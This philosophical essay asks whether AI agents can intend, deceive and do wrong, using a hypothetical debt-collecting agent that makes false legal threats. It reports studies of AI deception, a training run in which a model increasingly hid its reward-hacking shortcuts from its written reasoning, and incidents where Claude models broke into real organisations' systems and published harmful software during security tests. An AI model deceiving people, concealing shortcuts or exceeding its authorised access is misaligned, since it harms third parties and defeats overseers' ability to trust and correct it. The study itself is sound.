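| What the agent finds | Runs in which it claims that proceedings have begun | What the result counts against | What could still explain it |
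|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | 72 | | |
| The customer has already paid | 3 | A habit of threatening every customer | A reflex triggered by the word "overdue" |
| Proceedings really have begun | 75 | A desire to say false things for their own sake | Indifference to whether the claim is true |
| The customer cannot read email until Monday | 9 by email, 58 by phone message | An aim only of having sent a letter | A rule about using channels that work |

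We would expect the drop from 72 to 3 if the agent wanted the money. But if the word "overdue" disappeared from the file once the customer had paid, we would see the same drop in an agent that produced stock threats whenever it read that word. To tell these apart, the experimenter could leave the invoice marked as overdue and record the payment only in the bank statement. An agent responding only to the word would still make threats, while an agent that wanted the money and had read the statement would have no reason to.

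The figures of 72 and 75 do not show that the agent never considered whether its claim was true, because a liar would also say that proceedings had begun if they really had. Most liars have no interest in falsehood itself and would be glad if what they said were true. Applied strictly, the counterfactual test therefore implies that the agent intended the customer to believe there was a court case but did not intend him to believe something false.

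That is too lenient because of how the test divides up outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face the same problem with a runaway trolley that someone diverts onto a loop, where it hits a man and stops before reaching five others. Whoever pulled the lever intended only the collision if the causal model treats the collision and the death as separate events, but intended the death if the model treats them as one. For the debt letter, it seems right to treat the customer's belief and its falsity as one outcome, because anyone who knows there is no court case and tries to make the customer believe in one is trying to deceive him.

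The experimenter still has to show that the agent knew. Suppose the agent's letters name the court and give the case number when the case is real, but are vague about both when the case is not real. The result of the agent's search would have influenced the wording, which is some evidence against indifference. A sceptic could reply that the agent copies a case number whenever it finds one.

In the last variant, the agent behaves as though the threat has to reach the customer to work, but it may only have learned to avoid broken channels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest a way to tell the difference. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly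 sceptical, the second explanation is more likely. To test the agent in a similar way, the customer could reply that he has phoned the court and there is no case. An agent that was trying to change his mind would drop the claim or find new support for it, whereas one with only a conditioned response would probably repeat it.

### When beliefs and aims are both uncertain

These inferences assume that changing a fact doesn't change the agent's aims. Ward and colleagues found a case where it may have. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make the explosive, which he named. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he had the knowledge. But GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive,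 in which case the added sentence changed its beliefs. Or it may have recognised them from the start, and the explicit mention made avoiding harm matter more to it than being helpful. In that case the sentence changed its aims, and GPT-4 may have taught him knowingly the first time.

Smith and colleagues argue that it is generally difficult to infer a language model's beliefs and desires from its actions. Beliefs, desires and actions are related, so knowing two of them often lets us infer the third. If a dog waits until everyone has left the room before it approaches a sandwich, we can work out what it believes because we know it wants the sandwich. With a language model, we see only the action and are unsure about both the beliefs and the desires.

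Several combinations of belief and desire would explain the debt letter. The agent may have known that there was no case and wanted to frighten the customer. It may have thought the job was a test or a story, with no real customer, and wanted to write what a ruthless debt collector would. Or it may have thought that firms say "proceedings have begun" when they start preparing a claim, and wanted to keep the customer informed.

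Smith and colleagues found some evidence of both kinds of uncertainty. They told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and then found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself, in which case its false statements were not lies. In another test, Gemini played a secret agent who assures the president that a facility is secure. Its answer included stage directions for the agent's posture and expression, which suggests that it was writing fiction. Gemini nearly always dropped such roles when asked to.

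The problem is most serious when a model only talks, because its statements are then both the behaviour to explain and the main evidence for explaining it. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents may be easier to study, since an agent can do something that contradicts what it says. In the debt letter case, the firm's instructions do not prove that the agent wanted the money, but they make that a reasonable first assumption, like the dog's appetite. If that assumption and the contents of the files predicted what the agent did in dozens of variants, anyone who thought it was writing a story would have to explain why it kept checking the bank statement.

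### Plans inside the network and reasons in writing

Researchers can also look for an aim inside the network before the system acts on it. In one couplet that Lindsey and colleagues studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". When they suppressed the model's representation of "rabbit", it ended the second line with "habit" instead. When they inserted the representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to that word.

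The couplet experiment found something close to what Davidson's theory requires, an internal state that helps cause what it represents, but only over a single line of verse. For the debt letter, researchers would have to find a state that represented the customer believing there was a court case before the agent wrote the threat, then remove that state and see whether the threat disappeared. This would be much harder than the couplet experiment, because a rhyme is a single word and researchers know what to look for.

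An easier test would be to ask the agent for its reasons, or to read the reasoning it wrote before it acted. Smith and colleagues think the written reasoning is useful evidence, because the models they studied struggled to carry out complicated deceptions without writing down a plan. But they warn that what a model writes does not always reflect how it reached its answer, and that more capable models may need to write down less.

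Training can make written reasoning less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly, and accidentally applied that penalty to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

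According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

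This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But it shows that a motive's absence from a model's written reasoning is only weak evidence that the model lacked it. If the debt-collecting agent wrote nothing in its reasoning about deceiving the customer, an investigator would need to know whether training had penalised it for mentioning deception. A written plan to deceive him would be better evidence of the agent's motive, especially if the agent then followed it.

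### Claude models that entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computers. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of work.

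Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of the exercise. In September, the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

The models were plainly trying to get into the systems they entered. They tried one method after another, sometimes for hundreds of steps. It is less clear whether they intentionally broke into real organisations, or intentionally did so without permission, and the answer varies by model.

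Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic reran key moments with extra evidence. The model carried on in 67% of runs with a record showing that the business was years old, compared with 69% without it. When a notice on the company's system forbade access, the model carried on in 23% of runs, and in nearly all of those it only read information. When a direct instruction said that access was prohibited, it never carried on. So Opus 4.7 intentionally entered a real company's system but did not intentionally enter it without permission.

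Anthropic calls this reckless, meaning that the model was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of its task. But Opus 4.7 seems more negligent than reckless, more like the clerk who misread the customer's name than the one who knew her letter might be false. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns, but when Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack, it admitted every time that it had gone too far.

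Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case, and the one that worries Anthropic most. It published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly wrote that the systems were real in only about 1% of its steps.

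That comparison may overstate the model's bias, because the copies saw the evidence without the instructions that had called the environment a simulation. An actor on a film set is right to assume that a police car is a prop, even though a passer-by would think it was real. Anthropic also notes that much of its models' training takes place in simulated environments, so they may lean towards assuming that a situation is simulated whenever they are unsure.

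The reruns are better evidence of recklessness. In them, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software. The share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. Only telling it outright that the machine was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the software as planned, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of runs.

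These results suggest that Mythos 5 did not intentionally attack a real organisation, since it was deterred by certainty that the target was real but not by evidence that it was fake. It may still have been reckless, like an actor who suspects that a prop gun is loaded but fires it at a colleague anyway, hoping it is empty. In the original run, Mythos 5 wrote at one point that the site seemed to be on the real internet and that publishing there would then be wrong. At the next step it decided that it was probably in a simulation, which it never tested systematically. If what it wrote reflects what it believed, it knew of the risk and argued itself out of taking it seriously.

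Some signs suggest that the model was less sure than it said. When Anthropic interrupted the run to ask whether it might be causing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, or 27% when Anthropic promised to keep its answer private. Anthropic also used a tool that describes a network's internal activity in ordinary language. In 44 of the 234 steps where the model called its environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this as only weak evidence, because the descriptions can be made up.

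Another explanation is that Mythos 5 tended to continue whatever it was doing. A reminder to stay within the limits of the exercise stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. Persistence is one of Bratman's marks of intention, but someone who had decided to respect a limit would not usually forget it three steps later. This tendency would make the model's reasoning less like a considered decision to run a risk, but it would not make the model much safer.

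The third model, an unreleased research system, did test whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It broke into an outside system but stopped its attack when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. It stopped every time when Anthropic started its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated. As with the couplets, changing a state partway through changed what followed, although here the researchers changed the model's written reasoning and not its internal activity. The model's written beliefs seem to have guided its actions, whereas new evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote but had little effect on what it did.

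Anthropic also tested the research model's aim by giving it an acceptable way to stop. The model had gone looking for other systems after its original target shut down. When new instructions let it abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time within four steps of discovering the shutdown. This suggests that it had been trying to finish the task, not to attack outsiders. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but the command to quit did not work.

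Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercise to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had said that their environment was simulated, which this time was true. The results cannot show whether either model would discount evidence that a target was real, because all the targets were simulated.

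## What it takes to possess a moral concept

Even if tests showed that the AI agent meant to deceive the customer with its debt letter, on Semler's account it would be no more open to moral judgement than a lion unless it also had moral concepts. Its fluent use of words like "wrong" and "dishonest" is some evidence that it has them, but a parrot can learn to say "that's cruel" without having the concept of cruelty. What else is needed to possess a moral concept depends partly on what a concept is.

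### Three accounts of concepts

Most philosophers of mind think that concepts are mental representations, Semler notes, while others take them to be abilities or abstract objects.

If concepts are representations, they are something like words in the mind. To have the concept of a promise is to have an internal state that stands for promises and can combine with other such states to form thoughts. Two beings could then talk about promises equally well even if one had the concept and the other relied on memorised responses. Someone who holds this view will want to look inside an AI system before deciding what concepts it has.

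If concepts are abilities, there is less need to examine a system's internal workings to tell whether it has a concept. Having the concept of a promise would mean being able to do certain things, such as telling a promise from a prediction and seeing that someone who makes a promise has a reason to keep it. A system that could do all of these things would have the concept, regardless of how it did them.

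On the third view, which goes back to Gottlob Frege, a concept exists outside anyone's mind, as the number seven does, and to possess it is to be able to grasp thoughts that contain it. This explains how two people can share a concept, but not what it is to grasp a thought. To explain that, we would probably have to appeal again to abilities or representations.

Semler looks at how a being uses a concept, without choosing between these accounts. Roughly, a being has a concept if it can apply the concept accurately and in sophisticated ways, as people do. It need not understand the concept deeply, since someone may sort foods into fruits and other things without knowing why a tomato counts as a fruit. Using a concept well amounts to possessing it if concepts are abilities, but is only evidence of possessing it if they are representations. That evidence is stronger when the being handles cases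 it could not have got right by memory or luck.

### Recombining thoughts

One sign that a being really uses a concept is that it can recombine the parts of its thoughts. According to Gareth Evans's generality constraint, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". So anyone who can think "the threat was cruel" and "the fee was unfair" must also be able to think "the threat was unfair" and "the fee was cruel", even if they believe neither. A child who applied "naughty" only to hitting, and could not even wonder whether some other act was naughty, would just have learned another name for hitting.

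A language model can produce all four sentences, but so could a program that shuffles words. To show that its thoughts are recombining, a system must also draw inferences from the new sentences. For example, someone who accepts that the threat was unfair but not cruel can infer that the objection to it is not how much it hurt, and that a gentler threat might be just as objectionable. Elisabeth Camp makes the related point that an animal might form a new combination only when it sees something that prompts it, whereas a thinker in the fuller sense can form one unprompted and reason from it. Moral deliberation needs this fuller ability because it is often about acts that nobody has yet performed.

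*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) points out that researchers have long asked whether animals and infants have concepts. Some of their criteria do not rely on language, and Semler cites three of these from Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels. The being must recognise objects and their properties when it meets them again, its responses must not depend entirely on what is in front of it, and it must have at least a small network of connected concepts.

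In an experiment by Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal, capuchin monkeys often refused a piece of cucumber after seeing another monkey get a grape. A monkey that does this may simply be disappointed. To credit it with the concept of unfairness, we would want it to notice unequal treatment with other rewards too, including when it did better than the other monkey. We would also want its reaction to depend on more than the sight of the grape, for instance on whether the other monkey had worked harder. And it should connect unfairness with something else, such as sharing.

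Language models have the opposite profile. They can learn a great deal from text about how moral words relate to one another, so they can explain at length how unfairness relates to desert. It is harder for them to recognise an unfair act that nobody has described in moral words.

### Borrowing a concept from other speakers

People have many concepts that they understand poorly. Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he used the word as part of a community in which other speakers could tell the difference. Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only the joints, and the patient accepts that he was mistaken. This suggests that he already had the ordinary concept of arthritis and held a false belief about it. If he had been using a private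 concept that also covered pains in the thigh, the doctor would have had nothing to correct.

Butlin argues that a chatbot could borrow human concepts in this way but a bare language model could not, because they have different functions. A bare language model's function is to produce probable continuations of text, which requires it to represent only words. A medical chatbot's function is to work out what is wrong with a patient and recommend what to do, and by far the most likely way to do that is to build up a representation of the patient's symptoms. It would have to represent a swollen ankle in one case and a swollen abdomen in another, so its representations would probably recombine as Evans requires. It would also have reason to accept correction. If it called a drawing in marker pen a tattoo and the patient corrected it, it should use the word differently from then on, as Burge's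 patient does with "arthritis".

Semler agrees that a chatbot is a better candidate than a bare model but denies that we can infer a system's representations from its function. The function of the mouth is to get food to the stomach, and the best design would be a separate tube for food. But evolution produced a design that works well enough, in which food and air share a passage and people sometimes choke. Training might likewise produce memorised phrases and rules of thumb that work well enough.

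This is a fair objection, since a function only suggests what to look for. But someone could discover that the throat is badly designed by seeing people choke. Similarly, a medical chatbot that relied on memorised phrases would tend to fail with unusual patients, so one that does well with them probably represents their symptoms. The objection is stronger for the debt-collecting agent. Its job requires it to keep track of customers, invoices and dates, but it could collect debts effectively without representing dishonesty. Butlin's argument would support attributing a moral concept to it only if something in its job or training depended on moral distinctions, for example if its developers had trained it to refuse to deceive people.

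Semler also worries that AI systems may acquire the wrong concepts. A program that sorts pictures of dogs and cats may rely on statistical patterns that mean nothing to us, and small changes to the background can make it mistake a dog for a cat. A hiring program that favours men arguably has an incorrect concept of a good employee. But people acquire concepts in different ways too. A blind person and a sighted person learn about apples differently, and everyone recognises colours without noticing the wavelengths that explain them. Acquiring a concept in an unusual way doesn't rule out possessing it if the being applies the concept to the right things and continues to do so when the examples change.

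Borrowing a word's meaning from other speakers helps less with some moral words than with "elm". Lawyers can settle whether something was perjury, as doctors can settle whether something is arthritis. But if nearly everyone in a town says that slavery is not wrong, an abolitionist who disagrees has not misused the word, and she may be the only person there applying it correctly. A system that gave up its view of what is wrong whenever most speakers disagreed would in effect be using "wrong" to mean "condemned around here". Children also begin by copying adults' use of the word, but they later start to disagree with them.

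### Thin and thick concepts

Philosophers call "wrong", "right" and "ought" thin concepts because they evaluate an act but barely describe it. "Cruel" and "treacherous" are thick concepts, Bernard Williams's term for concepts that both describe and evaluate. If someone tells us that the debt letter was wrong, we don't learn what was in it, but if they tell us it was a lie, we learn that the writer stated something they believed to be false.

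Some philosophers think a thick concept is just a description combined with a thin judgement, so that "cruel" means something like "causing needless suffering, and bad for that reason". John McDowell doubted that thick concepts can be split this way. A beating, a joke or a silence can be cruel, and it is hard to find a neutral description that fits all cruel acts and no others. McDowell thought someone who did not see the point of condemning cruelty would not know how to apply the word to new cases.

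If McDowell was right, a machine that correctly recognised new kinds of cruelty would show some grasp of what is bad about it. Otherwise, it might have learned only the descriptive part of the concept. That part seems easier to separate out for "lie" than for "cruel". Software could flag insurance claims that the claimants knew were false without treating lying as objectionable.

Semler finds it difficult to say exactly which moral concepts a moral agent needs, but considers wrongness an obvious candidate, along with concepts used in moral reasoning, such as pain and equality. Anscombe would have disagreed about wrongness. She recommended in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958) replacing "morally wrong" with more specific words like "untruthful" and "unjust", and observed that Aristotle had no term corresponding to "illicit". Suppose a community took her advice, and one of its members betrayed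 a friend, knowing that this was treachery and that treachery is shameful. It would be very odd to say that he did nothing wrong because his language had no general word for wrongness.

A thick concept can be enough if the being uses it to evaluate, and not merely as a descriptive label like "left-handed". A thin concept alone is probably not enough, because a being that could think "that was wrong" but had no idea of pain, promises or deceit would not know what to apply the thought to.

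This also suggests that a being may be open to moral judgement for some kinds of act before others. Just as Semler's giraffe could take the bank's money but not steal it, Suzie can do wrong by punching a classmate but perhaps not by infringing a copyright, if she has no idea that anyone can own a song. Semler treats openness to moral judgement as a yes-or-no matter, which it may be for each kind of act but seems not to be for all of them together. In the debt letter case, it matters whether the agent can think of the letter as a lie or a deception and count this against sending it, but not whether the agent understands what is at stake in euthanasia.

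### Telling morality from rules

Semler suggests that having moral concepts plausibly requires at least the ability to distinguish moral norms from conventional ones. The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed a test for this ability in the 1970s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Turiel's teacher Lawrence Kohlberg had held that young children see all wrong behaviour as behaviour that gets punished, but Turiel suspected that they see more to it than punishment.

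In a typical experiment, a child hears about someone pushing a classmate off a swing, or someone wearing pyjamas to school. The experimenter asks whether this was wrong and why, whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in another place or at another time. By the age of four, most children say that pushing would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, usually because it hurts someone, but that wearing pyjamas would be fine if the school allowed it.

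In 1995 James Blair gave a version of the test to prisoners charged with murder or manslaughter. Those who were not psychopaths answered much as ordinary adults do, but the psychopaths responded to both kinds of transgression the same way. Cordelia Fine and Jeanette Kennett concluded that psychopathic offenders could not be considered moral agents. Victor Kumar argued more cautiously that the results show an incomplete grasp of moral concepts but not a total lack of them.

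Neil Levy points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that Blair's sample was small, and that the psychopaths in it tended to deny that any transgression was acceptable, no matter who allowed it. They treated talking in class as if it were as wrong as hitting, rather than treating hitting as a mere breach of the rules. A prisoner who wants to seem reformed has an obvious reason to condemn everything, so these answers are a poor test of understanding.

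In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni and colleagues (2012) used a forced-choice format to try to limit such strategic answers. They tested 109 offenders with varying degrees of psychopathy and compared them with people outside prison. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he distinguished the two kinds of transgression, although some components of the score and some factors unrelated to psychopathy did. This larger study undermines Blair's evidence that psychopaths lack moral concepts, so Semler's psychopath, who knows that an assault is wrong, remains realistic. The study does not prove that psychopaths have these concepts, because someone could sort the cases correctly just by knowing how other people sort them.

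The test may also partly measure how bad each act seems to the child. David Shoemaker cites a study by Elizabeth Fitton and Ann Dowker in which ordinary children did not distinguish moral from conventional transgressions when both seemed equally serious to them.

Kelly, Stich and colleagues went further and questioned the distinction itself in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007). They noticed that researchers had nearly always used schoolyard harms, even when testing murderers. In an online survey of 1,635 adults, they asked about more grown-up harms as well. Each participant read two versions of one scenario and said whether the act was OK in each. In six of the nine scenarios, the versions differed in whether an authority allowed the act.

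| Act | OK when allowed | OK when forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Physical abuse of commandos in training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| A teacher spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abuse of prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

The two columns clearly differ, so not everyone judged harm to be wrong regardless of authority. Many participants also thought it had been OK to whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago but not in 2004. Kelly and colleagues conclude that the main findings of Turiel's school warrant substantial scepticism.

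The table is less damaging than it looks. For whipping, prisoner abuse and hair pulling, at least 78% of participants did not accept the act even when an authority allowed it. Permission can also change more than whether a rule forbids the act. A recruit who joins a commando unit knowing that instructors may rough him up has arguably consented to it, while a sergeant who does it against orders is also disobeying his superiors. Someone could consistently think that it is wrong to hurt people without their consent, even if the Pentagon allows it, and still give different answers to the two versions. The order in which participants read the versions also affected their answers in most of the scenarios. Paulo Sousa and two co-authors criticised the study, and Stich, Fessler and Kelly replied in *On the Morality of Harm*. Whether Turiel's test identifies moral judgements is an open question, according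 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Other researchers found people who treated apparently harmless acts as moral wrongs. Richard Shweder and colleagues asked Hindus in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar about an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father's death. The Hindus considered this a serious moral transgression, whereas Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Turiel and colleagues replied that the Hindus believed eating the chicken would prevent the father's soul from receiving salvation, which would be a terrible harm. If so, the two groups might share a moral concept and disagree only about what happens to souls. This reply does not cover the people Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues later found, who said that an act such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag harmed nobody but still judged it by the moral pattern.

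People can even do poorly on the test because they struggle with hypothetical questions. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin (2014), in *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?*, measured whether people reflect before giving the first answer that comes to mind. Those who scored low were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. It would be absurd to conclude that these adults lack the concept of wrongness. They may just find it hard to imagine a culture without the rule.

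A being can therefore have moral concepts without giving the answers that Turiel expected. A believer who thinks that cruelty is wrong only because God forbids it makes wrongness depend on an authority, but she certainly has the concept. A better minimum requirement is the ability to think that something is allowed but wrong, or forbidden but right. This applies the generality constraint to the concepts "allowed" and "wrong". The believer can think this way about human laws, and a four-year-old can do so about what a teacher allows or forbids. An AI agent that could not tell "company policy permits this letter" from "there is nothing wrong with this letter" would fail even this weaker requirement.

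### When a machine's "wrong" differs from ours

Suppose the agent can draw that distinction and says that the false threat was not wrong. It may disagree with us, or it may mean something else by "wrong". Semler suggests that perhaps no two people have quite the same concept of wrongness, since some connect it with lying and others do not. Taken literally, this implies that people who argue about whether lying is wrong never mean the same thing by "wrong". It is more sensible to say they share the concept but have different beliefs about it, but then we need to know what they share.

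Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". Their word and ours refer to different things, so we would not be contradicting each other if we said that water contains hydrogen and they said it does not.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons adapted the story in the early 1990s. On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise one another, but something different governs how they apply the words. Suppose our use ultimately depends on the consequences of acts, while theirs depends on fixed duties, perhaps because they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less readily than we do. We might then call a helpful lie right, and they might call it wrong. If moral words worked like "water", we would just be talking about different properties,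 but Horgan and Timmons thought it obvious that we would be disagreeing. They concluded that "wrong" cannot just mean whatever property regulates our use of the word.

A natural explanation is that people on both planets use the word for the same purpose. R. M. Hare made a similar point in 1952 with the example of a missionary who visits a tribe of cannibals. The cannibals apply a certain word to people who collect many scalps. Hare thought the missionary should still translate it as "good", because they use it to commend. On this view, a machine whose verdicts differ from ours means what we mean by "wrong" if it treats an act's being wrong as a reason against doing it and as calling for an apology or an excuse. Whether the machine must also be motivated to act accordingly, or feel anything, when it uses the word is a separate dispute.

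Janice Dowell argues against relying on the example because our intuitions about an imaginary language we don't speak are poor evidence of what its words mean. David Plunkett and Tim Sundell object that people can disagree without meaning the same thing by a word. If two sports fans argue over whether a racehorse is an athlete, they may mean different things by "athlete" and be arguing about how to use the word.

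Unlike people on another planet, however, language models learned "wrong" from us. When a model gives a strange verdict, we can therefore start by presuming that it is making a mistake with our concept, as Burge's patient did with "arthritis". But this presumption can fail. Imagine two agents that both defend the debt letter. The first says that the letter was fine because the customer owed the money and nobody got hurt, but changes its mind on learning that he took out a ruinous loan to pay. This agent has our concept and, at least to begin with, a mistaken view of the letter. The second says that the letter was fine because it was polite, and that it is wrong to shout at a man who is about to step in front of a bus. Making a letter ruder always changes its verdict, but learning about harm or deceit never does. This agent has the concept of rudeness and is using the wrong word for it.

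To tell whether an agent merely disagrees with us or has a different moral concept, we should first correct its factual beliefs, as Turiel's reply to Shweder suggests. We should then see whether it agrees with us about easy cases and what makes it change its mind. There may be no exact point at which a growing disagreement means that the agent has a different concept.

### What to look for in a system's use

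Possessing a moral concept is a matter of degree. Young children use moral concepts imperfectly but still seem able to do wrong. A system does not need to have every ability on this list perfectly, but the later ones are generally harder to fake.

- It sorts familiar cases correctly, calling the false threat a lie but not the polite reminder. Semler imagines a chatbot that, when asked, classes breaking a promise as moral and a left-handed handshake as conventional, but that misses the same features in conversation. Semler allows that it would possess moral concepts. That seems generous, since a memorised list could do as well.
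- It draws the right inferences. If the letter was a lie, the writer did not believe that proceedings had begun, and the customer has grounds for complaint that he would not have after an honest mistake.
- It applies the concept to new kinds of case that nobody has described in moral words, such as a true statement that someone has timed so that it will mislead.
- It separates morality from rules, and so can judge that a letter is wrong although company policy allows it.
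- It corrects its own use. If it has excused in a supplier what it condemned in a customer, it notices the inconsistency or accepts it when someone points it out. It then revises one of the two judgements for a reason, and does not simply agree with whoever spoke last.

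## Whether intentions or moral concepts require feeling or consciousness

An AI agent might apply "lie" and "wrong" correctly to new cases, and even correct its own mistakes about them, yet feel nothing as it wrote the debt letter. Many philosophers think such a system could not do wrong, because it would lack phenomenal consciousness. A being is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for it to be in some of its states. When someone touches a hot stove, their hand jerks away and they feel pain, but only the pain is phenomenal. Semler argues that neither intentional action nor moral concepts require phenomenal consciousness.

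Semler thinks that moral agents need what Ned Block called access consciousness, which means only that information in one part of the mind is available to other parts, such as memory and reasoning. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that works exactly as a human does but has no experiences, would still have access consciousness. If it touched a hot stove, it would scream and pull its hand away without feeling pain.

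A pang of guilt sometimes stops someone from sending a cruel email, and Semler accepts that feelings often help people use these capacities in this way. But that doesn't show that a being without experiences couldn't have them, just as the fact that sight helps people find their way around a city doesn't show that blind people can't.

### Unfelt beliefs and desires

Intentional action depends on beliefs, desires and intentions, and Semler thinks a state counts as one of these because of what it does. For example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country. Believing this doesn't feel like anything, and she may go years without thinking about it, but it leads her to pack her passport for a trip to Zurich. Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. When Ambre intends to raise her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but the intention doesn't feel like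 anything.

Some philosophers tie desire to pleasure. Semler replies that if getting what we want causes pleasure, the pleasure cannot be the desire, because a cause is distinct from its effect. This reply covers the pleasure of getting the marker but not the pleasure of looking forward to it, which might be part of wanting it. Thea's case is a better reply, because she can want the marker without looking forward to it.

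In the thesis, Semler says that once we have found some beliefs and desires with no feel to them, we can imagine a being that has no other kind. A critic will point out that Kaitlyn, Thea and Ambre are all conscious. Perhaps Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country counts as a belief only because she would consciously agree with it if someone asked her. If so, a being that could not think consciously might have no beliefs at all, and Semler's conclusion does not follow automatically. But Kaitlyn also acts on her belief when she packs the passport or corrects a friend who thinks Zurich is in Austria, and a zombie would do these things too. Anyone who denies that the zombie has the belief needs to explain what a conscious thought would add. Schwitzgebel's theory ties belief partly to experience, but most theories do not.

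### Himma on deliberation and blame

Himma holds that a moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely and must know right from wrong, and that both capacities presuppose consciousness. Semler attributes to Himma the more specific claim that deliberation and understanding require consciousness. The idea is attractive. When a clerk wonders whether to send a customer a false threat about an overdue bill, it is hard to picture her weighing the money and the customer's distress if she is aware of neither. A sleepwalker may unlock the front door and walk to the end of the road, but we would not say he had decided to go out.

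Semler's account of responding to reasons applies here, although it does not address Himma directly. An agent must pick out what matters morally, treat it as counting for or against an action, and change its decision when the reasons change. Semler does not include experience among these requirements. Deliberation still seems to need consciousness, and a distinction in Rousse's *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness* helps explain why. Rousse distinguishes the awareness involved in having experiences from reflective self-consciousness, a unified standpoint from which a subject can evaluate its own views and revise them in light of reasons. The sleepwalker lacks this standpoint, since he cannot stop and ask himself whether going out is a good idea. Himma may therefore be right that deliberation requires consciousness in Rousse's reflective sense, but would need a further argument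 to show that the reflecting must also feel like something.

Himma also argues that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel pride and shame. Bernáth (2021) makes a similar argument about blame in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* If you blamed a woman and she replied that she saw why you were angry, knew she should have acted differently and would do better, but felt nothing, you might wonder whether blaming her had any point, since telling her what was wrong with her action would have been enough. Bernáth concludes that blame is normally meant to cause painful emotions, so a being that cannot have them is not a proper target.

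This is a serious argument about responsibility. But the woman in the example did something wrong, as she admits, and her lack of remorse doesn't make us doubt it. The argument applies to wrongness only if acting wrongly requires being an agent that others could properly blame, which Himma believes and Semler denies.

### Knowing about pain from the outside

Some concepts that matter to morality, such as equality, have no particular feel. Others are connected with experience but do not depend on it. Semler says that someone can have the concept of sandpaper without having touched any, and can know what a promise is before anyone has broken one to them.

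Pain is a harder case, because what matters about it seems to be how it feels. Drawing on the philosopher Katalin Balog, Semler answers that we also have a third-person concept of pain. A dentist who asks whether a patient is in pain is thinking about pain without feeling any. A being that had only this concept could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations and how to meet them. Its grasp of the concept would be incomplete, but Semler holds that this is true of anyone's grasp of any concept.

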